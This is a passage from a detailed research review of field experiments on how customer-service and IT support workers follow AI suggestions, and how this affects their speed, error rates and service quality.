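There is some indirect evidence that shoppers switched the route on mainly for harder batches. Batches with the route on took about 93 seconds less than batches without it, after adjustment for the shopper, the date and features of the batch. If shoppers used the route mainly on harder batches, this comparison would understate the saving, because those batches would have been slow anyway. Knight and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using calibration glitches. A glitch on one batch made a shopper slightly less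 likely to use the route on the next, for reasons that may be unrelated to how hard the next batch was. This estimate gave a larger saving, 137 seconds, as expected if shoppers did use the route mainly on harder batches. But a glitch may also be a sign of a bad phone or connection that slows the shopper down in other ways, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

*The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers* (Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, 2023), a working paper that reports an earlier version of the research, found that less experienced shoppers used the guidance most. This fits the idea that people who know more ask for less help. But in the later paper, shoppers with above-median experience saved about 134 seconds per batch when they had the tool, while the rest took 23 seconds longer. The workers who use a tool most may therefore not be the ones who benefit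 most from it. Perhaps experienced shoppers could tell which directions were worth following.

### Why simple cases could go either way

A worker may ignore the AI on a simple case because she can answer just as quickly without it, like the practised agent in the cost model. The St. Gallen experiment fits this account, since the AI made no reliable difference on friendly calls. The New York hospital data also suggest that the AI may save little time, as NYU Tandon reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one.

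But a worker who knows the answer can also recognise a correct suggestion at a glance and send it. Because checking is so quick, these are the safest cases for following an AI. The Alibaba logs slightly support this explanation, since agents followed the assistant a little more on customers' first contacts, though these aren't always simple cases.

If agents ignore suggestions because they have their own replies, they should use fewer suggestions on simple cases as they build up more replies. If they accept suggestions because checking is easy, experienced agents should send correct ones quickly and without edits. A company could test these explanations by comparing the same agents' routine refund chats in their first and sixth months, provided the assistant hadn't changed.

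### One refund and one disputed return

An agent might have an assistant like Alibaba's, which shows her one line naming the problem and another proposing a next step. In his first contact, a customer writes that he sent back a kettle on Monday and asks where his refund is.

1. The agent reads the message and knows what he wants.
2. She glances at the order, which shows that the seller received the kettle yesterday and that the refund is due tomorrow.
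3. The assistant proposes telling him that the refund will arrive tomorrow. She can see at once that this is right.
4. She can send the suggestion or write the same thing herself.

If an agent takes about six seconds to read a suggestion on a simple case and twenty to type a reply, following the suggestion saves her about fourteen seconds. But if she has a saved reply that she can send in three seconds, reading the suggestion takes three seconds longer than answering without it. Agents on the same team can therefore differ in whether they follow suggestions on simple cases, depending on how quickly each can answer alone.

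Her next customer wants a refund for a coat and is contacting the seller for the fourth time. In her first contact, she sent photos of a torn lining. In the second, the seller refused to pay and blamed her for the damage. In the third, an agent promised her by phone that she could return the coat for free, but didn't record the promise.

1. The assistant's first line names the problem as a dispute over damage. This saves the agent from working it out from the records of earlier contacts, so the length of the history makes the AI more useful.
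2. The second line proposes asking for photographs. If the agent follows it at once, she will ask the customer for something she has already sent. To notice this, she has to look at the file, which is the work she hoped to avoid.
3. If she does look, she still has to decide whose story to believe. She is unsure, so a recommendation from the AI would carry more weight with her than it did on the kettle. But the AI can't examine the coat either.
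4. Neither she nor the AI knows about the promise. The customer does.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the suggestion has missed something important and that sending a bad reply costs 20 yuan. Reading the file takes three minutes and catches half the problems. Asking the customer what other agents have already told her takes half a minute of the agent's time and catches 70%. As in the earlier cost model, a minute is worth 0.50 yuan in a quiet hour and 2 yuan in a rush.

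| Choice | Expected cost, quiet hour | Expected cost, rush |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the suggestion at once | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Read the file first | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| Ask the customer first | 2.65 | 3.40 |

With these invented numbers, reading the file is worthwhile in a quiet hour but not in a rush, and asking a quick question is the best choice in both. The table leaves out the annoyance the customer may feel at having to repeat herself. But if the record is likely to have a gap, asking the person who knows may take less effort than checking the AI against the same incomplete record.

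The agent asks, learns about the promise and types her own reply arranging a free return. The log records the suggestion as ignored, even though its first line helped her. If agents often use the assistant this way, they could truthfully say that it helps on complex cases while their logs show that they follow its suggestions no more often on those cases than on simple ones.

### Which kinds of complexity raise following?

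Workers most clearly follow AI suggestions more often when a case requires a hard judgement, at least on questions with a right answer. They probably also follow them more often when a case has a long history, because working through it unaided is so slow. The evidence for this is less direct. It shows that staff ask for summaries and often work faster with them, but it doesn't show that they follow a larger share of suggestions as files get longer.

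Workers who know what information the AI has missed are less likely to follow its suggestion, or they edit it first. Workers who don't know have no reason to do either, and they are less likely to know when the case history is long.

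## How much faster does work get when only some suggestions are used?

The overall time saving is much smaller than the saving on each suggestion a worker follows. At Alibaba, access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's issue by 8.2% but shortened chats by only 1.1%. In a study of technical support, where suggestions appeared throughout much longer chats, agents with an assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. In both workplaces, the weaker agents sped up the most.

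### How partial use dilutes a gain

The effect of access is the effect of use, scaled down by how much more often workers use the tool:

effect of access = rise in usage rate × effect of use.

In Alibaba's trial, access raised the usage rate by 25.4 percentage points. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat cuts identification time by 32.3% and chat length by 4.2%. Multiplying gives the effects of access:

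- identification time: 0.254 × 0.323 ≈ 0.082, or 8.2%
- chat length: 0.254 × 0.042 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

In seconds, access saved an average of 3.2 on identifying the issue and 5.7 on the whole chat.

These percentages are coefficients from regressions on the logarithm of time, and reading such coefficients directly as percentages overstates large reductions. The exact reduction for the 32.3% figure is about 28%. The figure for chat length is too small for this to matter, but it is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access runs from about 0.1% to 2.1%. When Ni and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the effect of use on chat length rose from 4.2% to 7.5%.

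Chat length also changes little because identifying the issue is a small part of a chat. It takes about 36 of the 466 seconds in an average chat, so even an assistant that cut this time to zero would shorten chats by only 8%. Much of the rest is spent waiting for customers, who take a total of 261 seconds to reply and didn't reply significantly faster when agents used the assistant. Agents did reply faster, including at the end of the chat, where the assistant makes no suggestions.

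### Why the lottery matters

Slower agents used the assistant more, so comparing chats with and without it would be misleading. Ni and colleagues instead used the random assignment of access as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much people use a tool but is otherwise unrelated to how fast they work.

1. Chance decided who got the assistant, so a difference in speed between the two groups should come from access.
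2. Agents without access couldn't use the assistant at all, so the difference in usage comes from access too.
3. If access changes speed only through use, dividing the difference in speed by the difference in usage gives the effect of use.

Agents who never used the assistant showed no detectable change, which supports the third step, but this evidence is weak for chat length. Their chats got 0.8% shorter, give or take about 1.6 percentage points, while the average effect of access was only 1.1%. If access alone shortened everyone's chats by 0.8%, the effect of use would be about 1% instead of 4%.

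The estimate also weights agents by how often they followed the assistant. An agent who followed it in 60% of chats gets six times the weight of one who followed it in 10%, and an agent who never followed it gets no weight.

The effect of use therefore doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba made everyone follow every suggestion. Suppose an agent handles four chats. In the first, she follows the suggestion and saves 12 seconds. In the next two, her own reply is just as quick. In the fourth, the suggestion names the wrong problem, and correcting it after sending would take her an extra 20 seconds. She saves 12 seconds in total if she can choose which suggestions to follow, but would lose 8 if she had to follow all four. A manager who applied the effect of use to all four chats would expect her to save 48 seconds.

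The error could also go the other way if agents are ignoring suggestions that would save them time. The trial can't show which is more common, because agents chose which suggestions to follow.

### Which agents use it and which speed up

Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. Negative numbers in the table mean less time.

| Agents by earlier rating | Usage rate | Identification time, effect of access | Identification time, effect of use | Chat length, effect of access |
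|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.6% | −16.8% | −5.9% |
| Second | 25.3% | −11.0% | −36.2% | −1.6% (not significant) |
| Middle | 21.9% | −11.5% | −46.2% | −2.3% |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −7.4% | −37.8% | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −4.0% | −18.3% | +1.3% (not significant) |

Every group identified issues faster, but only the lowest and middle fifths had significantly shorter chats. The lowest-rated agents used the assistant more than twice as often as the highest-rated, but each use cut identification time by about the same percentage for both groups. The middle group saved the most per use. So workers who use the assistant more often don't necessarily save more time per use.

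The differences between the groups are less certain than the overall results. Some agents in the lowest fifth had probably had a bad month, with unusually difficult customers and long chats, and would have sped up anyway. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents who didn't have the assistant would remove this effect. The published tables list adjustments for each agent, each day and a few changing conditions such as concurrency, but not for how each fifth changed over time without the assistant. Part of the 5.9% may be a return to normal. The same problem could be larger for customer ratings, because those ratings define the groups.

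The best-rated agents started chats faster but didn't finish them sooner. When they used the assistant, they took 8.6% longer to reply and spent about 24% more time away in other chats, though the 24% estimate is only weakly significant. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these agents handle several chats at once. Switching to chats where they would find another suggestion doesn't explain why only the best-rated agents spent longer away. About half of their switches were to chats in the opening stage, where those suggestions appear, but the share was similar or higher in the other groups.

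In Alibaba's later survey, 67.7% of top-ranked agents still agreed that the suggestions made them faster, perhaps because they noticed the quick start more than the slow finish.

### Longer chats with suggestions throughout

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 agents who gave small American businesses technical support by chat. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Their employer, a large software company, introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to suggest replies throughout the chat, and also linked to technical documents.

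Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how agents' work changed when they got the assistant with how other agents' work changed over the same months. Access was randomised only in a pilot with about 50 workers. For everyone else, managers decided when each agent would attend the training that came with access.

| Outcome | Average before access | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
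| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (about 15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15.2%) |

Shorter chats explain only part of the extra output. If each agent had kept the same number of chats open, making chats 8.5% shorter would have raised chats per hour by about 9%. The rest came from handling more chats at once. An agent who takes 2.4 chats an hour, each lasting 43 minutes, has an average of 1.7 open at any moment, and the same calculation gives 1.8 with the assistant.

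These gains may have been so much larger than Alibaba's because the chats were more than five times as long, agents spent most of that time diagnosing technical problems, and the suggestions continued after the opening. Nobody has varied these features separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Both assistants are much weaker than current models, so a new tool may produce gains of a different size.

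With the assistant, agents in the lowest fifth for skill resolved 36% more issues an hour, while those in the highest fifth showed no significant change. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, and those with over a year showed no gain. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't.

### Does following cause the gain?

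On average, the technical support agents followed 38% of suggestions. This figure is not directly comparable with Alibaba's 21.5%, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the share of suggestions that agents followed, while Ni and colleagues measure the share of chats in which agents followed at least one. An agent who follows one of ten suggestions in a chat scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

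The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month became 10% more productive, and the fifth who followed the most became close to 25% more productive. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gain, or the agents who followed the most may have been those the tool could help most. An agent with few replies of her own has more to gain from a good suggestion, and so more reason to follow it.

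Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that agents followed more suggestions over time. The third of agents who followed the fewest began by following less than 20% of suggestions, and by the fifth month their rate had risen by more than half. This is weak evidence that following suggestions helps. If these agents had been right to ignore the assistant, they should have kept ignoring it, but habit or convenience could produce the same rise. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else despite gaining little from it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may come to rely on the assistant too much.

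Another test came when the assistant stopped working for minutes or hours and agents who were used to it had to manage alone. During these breakdowns, they still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first had access. The improvement was small if the breakdown came a month after they got the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

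This suggests that agents learn from the replies they send. But their chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and it would be odd if losing it made them even faster. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and chats during breakdowns may have been easier.

If agents learn from the suggestions, dividing by the current usage rate overstates the effect of use, because it credits today's suggestions with time that agents save through what they learned months ago. This is probably a minor problem in Alibaba's four-week trial, since the technical support agents showed little sign of learning after one month. It could be serious in a workplace that has had an assistant for a year. A falling usage rate there might mean that agents have learned the replies and no longer need to click on them.

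### Common and rare problems

The assistant also saved different amounts of time on different problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted chats by how common their topic was.

| Topic | Share of chats | Reduction in chat length |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, taxes and account access | 50% | About 10% |
| Moderately rare topics | 15% | About 14% |
| Rarest topics | 10% | About 11% |

The assistant helped most with problems that were common enough for it to have learned but too rare for most agents to know well. Agents already know how to reset a password, so even a perfect suggestion saves them little time. On the rarest topics, the assistant had less training data and sometimes made no suggestion.

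The time saved also depended on the agent's own experience. Among topics that were equally common across the company, the assistant cut chat length by 15% on those the agent had seen least and by 10% on those the agent had seen most. So the assistant can save two workers different amounts of time on the same case, depending on how much its suggestions add to what each already knows.

### Experience doesn't always work the same way

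Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 customer-service agents and over 250,000 conversations. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that agents replied 22% faster with AI suggestions. The company introduced the tool to different agents on different dates, and their tenure and earlier speed didn't predict who got it first.

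The article also reports that a hypothetical brand-new agent would reply about 70% faster, but the difference between actual groups of newer and more experienced agents was much smaller. The results in the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* convert to a fall in reply time of about 36% for agents with less than 190 days in the job and 28% for those with more. The exact size of the average effect is also uncertain, ranging from about 16% to 33% depending on the statistical method.

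Reply times fell most when customers were complaining again about the same problem, even though agents adopted suggestions less often for these complaints than for requests to cancel a subscription. This may be because the assistant could pull the relevant details from the company's database. That fits the earlier point that an assistant can reduce how much a worker has to read on a case with a history, even when she writes her own reply. But the adoption measure counts only suggestions that agents copied exactly, so it misses any they reworded.

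But newcomers don't always benefit. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, by Allen and Choudhury, reports an experiment with 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. An employee with a computer problem submits a "ticket", and support staff look for the right set of instructions among more than 7,000. The company had built a tool that lists the sets most likely to be right and carries out the one the worker picks. The first set it listed was right about 90% of the time.

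Each worker had four hours for eight tickets. Typically, they were meant to solve four by hand and near-copies of those four with the tool. Overall, workers solved about the same share of tickets with the tool as without it. Those with moderate experience did better with the tool, those with ten or more years did about the same, and those with up to three years did worse.

Both novices and veterans often turned down correct advice, but apparently for different reasons. Novices tended to give up on harder tickets, which took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer to solve than the tickets the novices attempted. In interviews, novices said they didn't know enough to judge the advice. Veterans turned down advice on easy and hard tickets alike. They felt responsible for what might happen to connected systems, and several refused to run instructions "blindly".

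The type of suggestion may explain why new chat agents gained while new IT workers didn't. A new chat agent can read a proposed reply and see whether it makes sense. The IT workers saw only a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster", then had to check the settings before the tool changed a live system. The new ones may not have known enough to tell whether a suggestion was safe to follow, which would have made it of little use to them.

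The experiment probably overstates the harm of rejecting advice. Allen and Choudhury counted a ticket as unsolved if the worker released it from the tool, but in ordinary work somebody would then solve it by hand. The company would lose only the time the worker spent considering the advice.

### When saved time doesn't become output

An Alibaba agent who handles 60 chats a day would save less than six minutes a day if each chat took 5.7 seconds less. That isn't enough time for another average chat, and she could take one only if a customer was waiting. In a quiet hour, she would have longer gaps between customers.

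Ni and colleagues don't report an estimate of the assistant's effect on chats per hour, but their published totals allow a rough check. In the four weeks before the trial, agents who later got the assistant averaged about 248 chats each, compared with 236 for the other agents. During the trial, the averages were about 188 and 192. These totals show no sign that the assistant increased output, but they aren't adjusted for hours worked and may not include every chat.

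If the number of customers is fixed, an employer can benefit only through shorter waits or fewer working hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. Even this estimate may be too high, because the company gave each new chat to an available agent. Agents who finished sooner with the assistant may have taken chats that colleagues without it would otherwise have handled. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the increase in the company's total output.

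Zhang and Narayandas looked for this problem in their own experiment. As more agents got the tool, reply times didn't change among those still waiting for it, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. But reply time is an indirect test, because an agent can lose chats to a faster colleague without any change in her own reply time.

An agent who handles several chats at once can also spend the time she saves on one chat working on another. If she sends her first reply ten seconds sooner, she may then wait just as long for the customer to answer or for the seller to approve a refund, and the first chat won't necessarily end any earlier.

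Suggestions that workers reject take time too. If a worker follows a share u of suggestions, saves s seconds on each of those and spends r seconds reading each one she rejects, her average saving is

u × s − (1 − u) × r.

Suppose a worker spends three seconds on each suggestion she rejects. If she follows 21.5% of suggestions, each one she follows must save her at least 11 seconds for the tool to save any time overall. If she follows 38%, each must save about five seconds. In the joke experiment, people who consulted the algorithm without simply taking its answer often saved no time, as the formula implies they would if considering the advice took as much time as it saved.

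The 3.2 seconds that access to the assistant saved Alibaba's agents on identifying the issue is a net gain, because it already accounts for any time they lost on suggestions they rejected. Dividing 3.2 by 0.254 gives a saving of about 13 seconds for each chat in which an agent follows the assistant, assuming that access made no difference to the time spent in other chats. But if agents lost two seconds in each of those other chats, following must have saved about 18 seconds. A company in that position could speed up work by showing fewer of the suggestions that agents reject, even if agents didn't follow any more of them.

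## Do workers accept the right suggestions, and what happens to error rates?

Workers usually follow correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, but the difference can be very small. Alibaba's agents followed 22.8% of the suggestions that agreed with the issue they finally recorded and 19.1% of those that didn't. Access to the assistant raised their customer ratings slightly but didn't change repeat contacts. Pressure often changes how readily people accept advice, but there is less evidence that it changes how well they tell good advice from bad.

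### How following turns into errors

With an assistant, a worker can make an error in three ways. She can ignore a right suggestion and get the case wrong herself, follow a wrong suggestion, or reject a wrong suggestion and then make a mistake of her own. Adding these together gives her error rate:

error rate = (1 − e)(1 − a)h₁ + e[b + (1 − b)h₂].

Here e is the AI's error rate, a is how often the worker follows the AI when it is right, and b is how often she follows it when it is wrong. Her own error rate is h₁ on the cases the AI gets right and h₂ on the cases it gets wrong. h₂ is usually higher than h₁ because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

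1. The AI is right in a share 1 − e of cases. The worker makes no error when she follows it. In the share 1 − a that she answers herself, she is wrong at the rate h₁.
2. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases. Following it (b) always produces an error. When she answers herself (1 − b), she is wrong at the rate h₂.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a worker without its help would be wrong in 10% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of the cases it gets wrong.

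| Worker | Follow-when-right rate | Follow-when-wrong rate | Error rate | Part due to following wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 12% | – |
| Careful | 60% | 20% | 8% | 2 points |
| Rushed | 90% | 80% | 9.5% | 8 points |
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10 points |

The rushed worker accepts four out of five wrong suggestions but still makes fewer errors than she would without the AI. A manager who compared error rates before and after introducing the AI would see an improvement and might not notice how little workers check its suggestions.

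Her errors also differ in kind, because most of them now come from the AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people made more systematic errors when reviewing a machine's suggestions than when working alone. If an assistant misreads one refund rule, every agent who follows its suggestion will give customers the same wrong answer.

Rushing probably makes the worker's own answers worse too. Suppose h₁ rises to 15% and h₂ to 40%. Without the AI, she would now be wrong in 17.5% of cases. If she follows suggestions as the rushed worker does, her error rate is about 10.2%, compared with 10.6% if she follows them as the careful worker does. Accepting more suggestions is now slightly better than being selective, because her own answers have got worse. The AI also lowers the error rate more in the rush (by about 7 points) than it did for the careful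 worker in normal conditions (4 points).

A better AI has a similar effect. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and the worker's own error rates are again 10% and 30%, the rushed worker makes errors in 5.3% of cases and the careful one in 6.0%. So if workers follow the AI more often during busy hours, that does not by itself indicate a problem.

The rushed worker in the table differs from the careful one in two ways: she accepts suggestions more readily, and she is worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It assumes that each suggestion gives the worker an impression of how sound it is, that right suggestions look sounder on average, and that she follows any suggestion that looks sound enough. Her ability to tell them apart is then

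discernment = z(a) − z(b),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful worker scores 1.1 and the rushed one 0.4. Someone who follows suggestions at random scores 0.

If the careful worker became more willing to follow suggestions without losing any discernment, the share she follows could rise to 90% of right suggestions and 57% of wrong ones. Her error rate would then be 7.9%, almost the same as before, so the harm in this example comes from the loss of discernment.

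The error formula assumes that the worker is as accurate on the suggestions she ignores as she would be on all such cases without the AI. Real workers probably ignore suggestions most often when they are sure of their own answer, so they would make fewer errors than the formula predicts. When there are only two possible answers, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, because rejecting a right suggestion always produces an error and rejecting a wrong one never does. In that case Lin, the agent in the first example who followed 70% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, would be wrong in 28 cases out of 100, compared with 32 if she worked alone and 20 if she followed every suggestion.

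### How selective were Alibaba's agents?

The gap between 22.8% and 19.1% gives Alibaba's agents a discernment of about 0.13, which is close to random. But both rates depend on a rough measure of whether a suggestion was right.

Alibaba requires agents to choose an issue category, such as refund or exchange, when a chat ends. Ni and colleagues inferred a category for each AI suggestion by searching for keywords, first in the proposed next step and then in the stated problem. They counted the suggestion as a match if its category was the same as the one the agent chose.

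Keyword matching can count wrong suggestions as right. Refunds make up over three quarters of the chats, so a suggestion can match by mentioning a refund even if it promises money that the seller has refused to pay. Matching can also count harmless suggestions as wrong. About 24% of suggestions were generic, such as "How may I help you?", and counted as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact. Another 7% counted as mismatches because they contained none of the keywords. Because of both kinds of misclassification, agents may have been more selective than measured.

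The timing creates a problem in the other direction, because an agent chooses the category after seeing the suggestion, which may influence what she records. Suppose a customer complains about both a late refund and a shipping fee. If the agent follows a suggestion about the fee, the conversation may turn to the fee, and she may record a shipping-fee issue. The suggestion then matches the recorded category partly because she followed it.

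The published rates imply that the agent's category matched the suggestion's in about 69% of the chats where agents followed the suggestion and 64% of those where they didn't. If following a suggestion led agents to adopt its category in just one of every twenty such chats, that would produce the whole gap even if they chose suggestions at random. So agents' true selectivity could be considerably higher than it appears from these figures, or close to zero.

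The best-rated fifth of agents followed 19.7% of matching suggestions and 15.5% of the others. The lowest-rated fifth followed 40.4% and 37.0%. Because the gap between the two rates is similar in both groups, Ni and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the best agents are better at spotting the AI's errors. The best-rated agents may be slightly better, since they score about 0.16 on the discernment scale and the lowest-rated score about 0.09, but both scores are very low.

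We would expect low selectivity if agents judged suggestions mostly by how plausible they sounded, and they took only six to eight seconds on average, which left little time to do more.

Even so, following the suggestions could reduce errors. If the true follow-when-right and follow-when-wrong rates were 22.8% and 19.1%, and the other numbers were the same as in the error example, the error rate would fall from 12% to 11.3%. Following the same number of suggestions at random would lower it to about 11.6%, so more than half of this small benefit would come from the AI being right more often than the agent.

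### What happened to service quality

Alibaba has no direct count of agents' errors. It has customer ratings for about 15% of chats, and it records whether a customer returns with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, from 3.46. It also reduced the share of one- and two-star ratings by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. Repeat contacts did not change, and the estimate rules out an average change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

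Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to limits on what agents are allowed to do. The assistant can help an agent understand a problem and reply sooner, but it can't authorise a refund that Alibaba's rules forbid. A customer who wants that refund may appreciate the faster service and still contact support again the next day.

The chat records support the first half of this explanation. Besides replying faster, agents who used the assistant sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. The customers seem to have had less work. Fewer pictures could also mean that agents reached conclusions on less evidence, but then more customers should have come back, and on average they didn't.

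Repeat contacts are an imprecise measure of errors, though. Customers return for many reasons unrelated to the agent, and some who got a wrong answer give up. If the assistant cut errors by 0.7 percentage points, as in the example above, and half of all errors brought the customer back, repeat contacts would fall by only 0.35 points. The trial could easily miss a change that small in either direction.

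The effects of access also differ widely between agents, which the averages don't show. The table gives the effects for the same five groups as in the speed results.

| Agents by earlier rating | Customer rating | Dissatisfied customers (percentage points) | Repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 | 0.0 |
| Second | +0.19 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle | +0.08 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
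| Fourth | −0.02 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 | +0.9 |

The changes in ratings and dissatisfaction are statistically significant for every group except the fourth. For repeat contacts, only the increase in the highest fifth is significant.

### Why might the best agents have got worse?

Ni and colleagues think the cause is the same disruption that may have slowed these agents' replies, with more of their attention going to other chats.

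The timing of the delays fits this explanation. When the best-rated agents used the assistant, they replied no more slowly in the opening stage, where the suggestions appear. Their replies took about 16% longer while they carried out the solution (an estimate that is only weakly significant) and about 17% longer at the end of the chat. Using the assistant also raised repeat contacts within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points, while later repeat contacts hardly changed. Customers who return within ten minutes probably left with something unsettled, whereas a wrong solution would often take longer to notice.

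So an agent might send the suggested diagnosis, switch to another chat while the first customer reads it, and get absorbed there. The first customer loses patience or misses the closing question, and soon has to start again with someone else.

Ni and colleagues considered two other explanations and rejected both.

- **The best agents got harder cases or worse suggestions.** Alibaba's matching algorithm uses agents' past performance, so this is possible. But the mix of issues in each fifth stayed much the same after the trial began, and suggestions matched the recorded issue about as often for the best-rated agents as for the lowest-rated. This evidence is limited, because the categories are broad and the match is the same rough measure as before. A polite request for a refund and a bitter dispute over one both count as refunds. The random assignment helps more, since the best-rated agents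 without the assistant worked under the same matching rules.
- **The best agents relied too much on bad suggestions.** They followed the assistant less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents and were about as selective. In the later survey, they were also more sceptical of it.

The effect also seems too large for overreliance alone to explain. Judging by the overall rates, about 35% of suggestions were mismatches, and the best-rated agents followed 15.5% of those, which comes to about 5% of their chats. Even if each of these suggestions had turned a satisfied customer into a dissatisfied one, dissatisfaction would have risen by about 5 points, less than the estimated 7.

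But agents used the tool in only 18% of their chats. For the tool alone to cause a 7-point rise, using it would have to make a top-rated agent's customer about 37 percentage points more likely to be dissatisfied. An effect that large is hard to explain by any mechanism, which makes it more likely that something else contributed.

Luck is the most likely explanation, and it may also explain part of the lowest-rated agents' gain in speed. Agents in the trial received an average of about 38 ratings each in the four weeks used to sort them into fifths. Individual ratings vary so much that an average of 38 of them is typically off by about 0.3 points. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the top fifth's ratings would have fallen by about 0.15 points even without the assistant, as their luck faded.

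The top fifth's average fell by 0.16 points, from 4.01 to 3.85. The estimated effect is larger, at −0.28, because ratings were generally rising, so luck might explain about half of it. As with the speed results, the adjustments that Ni and colleagues list don't seem to remove the effect of luck, and their estimates stay close to the simple before-and-after changes. In the lowest fifth, for example, ratings rose by 0.80 points, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81.

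Luck is a less obvious explanation for the quick repeat contacts, since Alibaba didn't sort agents by them. But luck may still have played a part, because a month of easy customers probably brings both good ratings and few repeat contacts.

The attention explanation also has weaknesses. The increase in time away is only weakly significant, and it is one of many results for five groups of agents and three stages of a chat, so a few would look significant by chance. Nobody assigned agents to switch between chats more or less often, so the trial can't show that switching caused the lower ratings. Ni and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Some harm to the best-rated agents is plausible, but the published figures for both that harm and the gains for the lowest-rated agents are probably too large.

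### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

An agent who rejects a suggested reply has to write another one. Beck and colleagues tested how much this extra work matters in an experiment with 2,784 online workers, mostly without specialist knowledge, who checked greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had chosen these figures, so they could control which ones were wrong.

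Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The other half also had to find the right figure and type it in, so rejecting a suggestion took them more work, but accepting one did not.

Workers who had to supply the correction accepted more figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for workers' characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made them more willing to accept any suggestion without making them noticeably worse at judging which ones were right, although the paper's abstract emphasises the wrong figures they accepted.

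The balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, four of the figures were wrong. At that rate, accepting more suggestions does a lot of harm. If the AI were wrong in one case out of ten, accepting more suggestions would usually improve accuracy, because far more of them would be right. It could still be worse overall if accepting a wrong suggestion caused serious harm.

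The kind of error affected how often workers caught it much more than the extra work did. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to catch. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

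Workers also spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, averaging 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. Even with nearly a minute per table, they gave no sign of sensing which suggestions needed a closer look. A customer-service agent with six seconds may notice that a suggestion names the wrong product, but she is unlikely to notice that it misapplies the returns policy.

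Workers who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Neither did the quality of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half.

These workers had extra work for each rejection but no queue or deadline, so their conditions differed from a busy hour. The closest evidence on time pressure is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, where a countdown slightly raised reliance but not the rate of harmful switches. This also looks more like a greater readiness to accept suggestions than a reduced ability to tell good ones from bad, though the experiment was small. Neither study had people do several tasks at once, the condition that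 research on complacency gives most reason to worry about.

### Higher stakes

People might judge advice more carefully when mistakes cost them more. Two experiments have tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, the 52 participants had different amounts at stake. For some, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on reaching 75% accuracy. For others, it was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus depended on reaching 90%. Those with more at stake took longer over their decisions with the AI and gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, and they were no more accurate overall.

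Johnson also looked at cases where a person's unaided diagnosis had been right and the AI was wrong. When little was at stake, people who took longer were much more likely to stick to the right diagnosis. This advantage disappeared when more was at stake. Johnson says the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates for time and stakes roughly cancel out, so longer decisions in that group were no better or worse than shorter ones.

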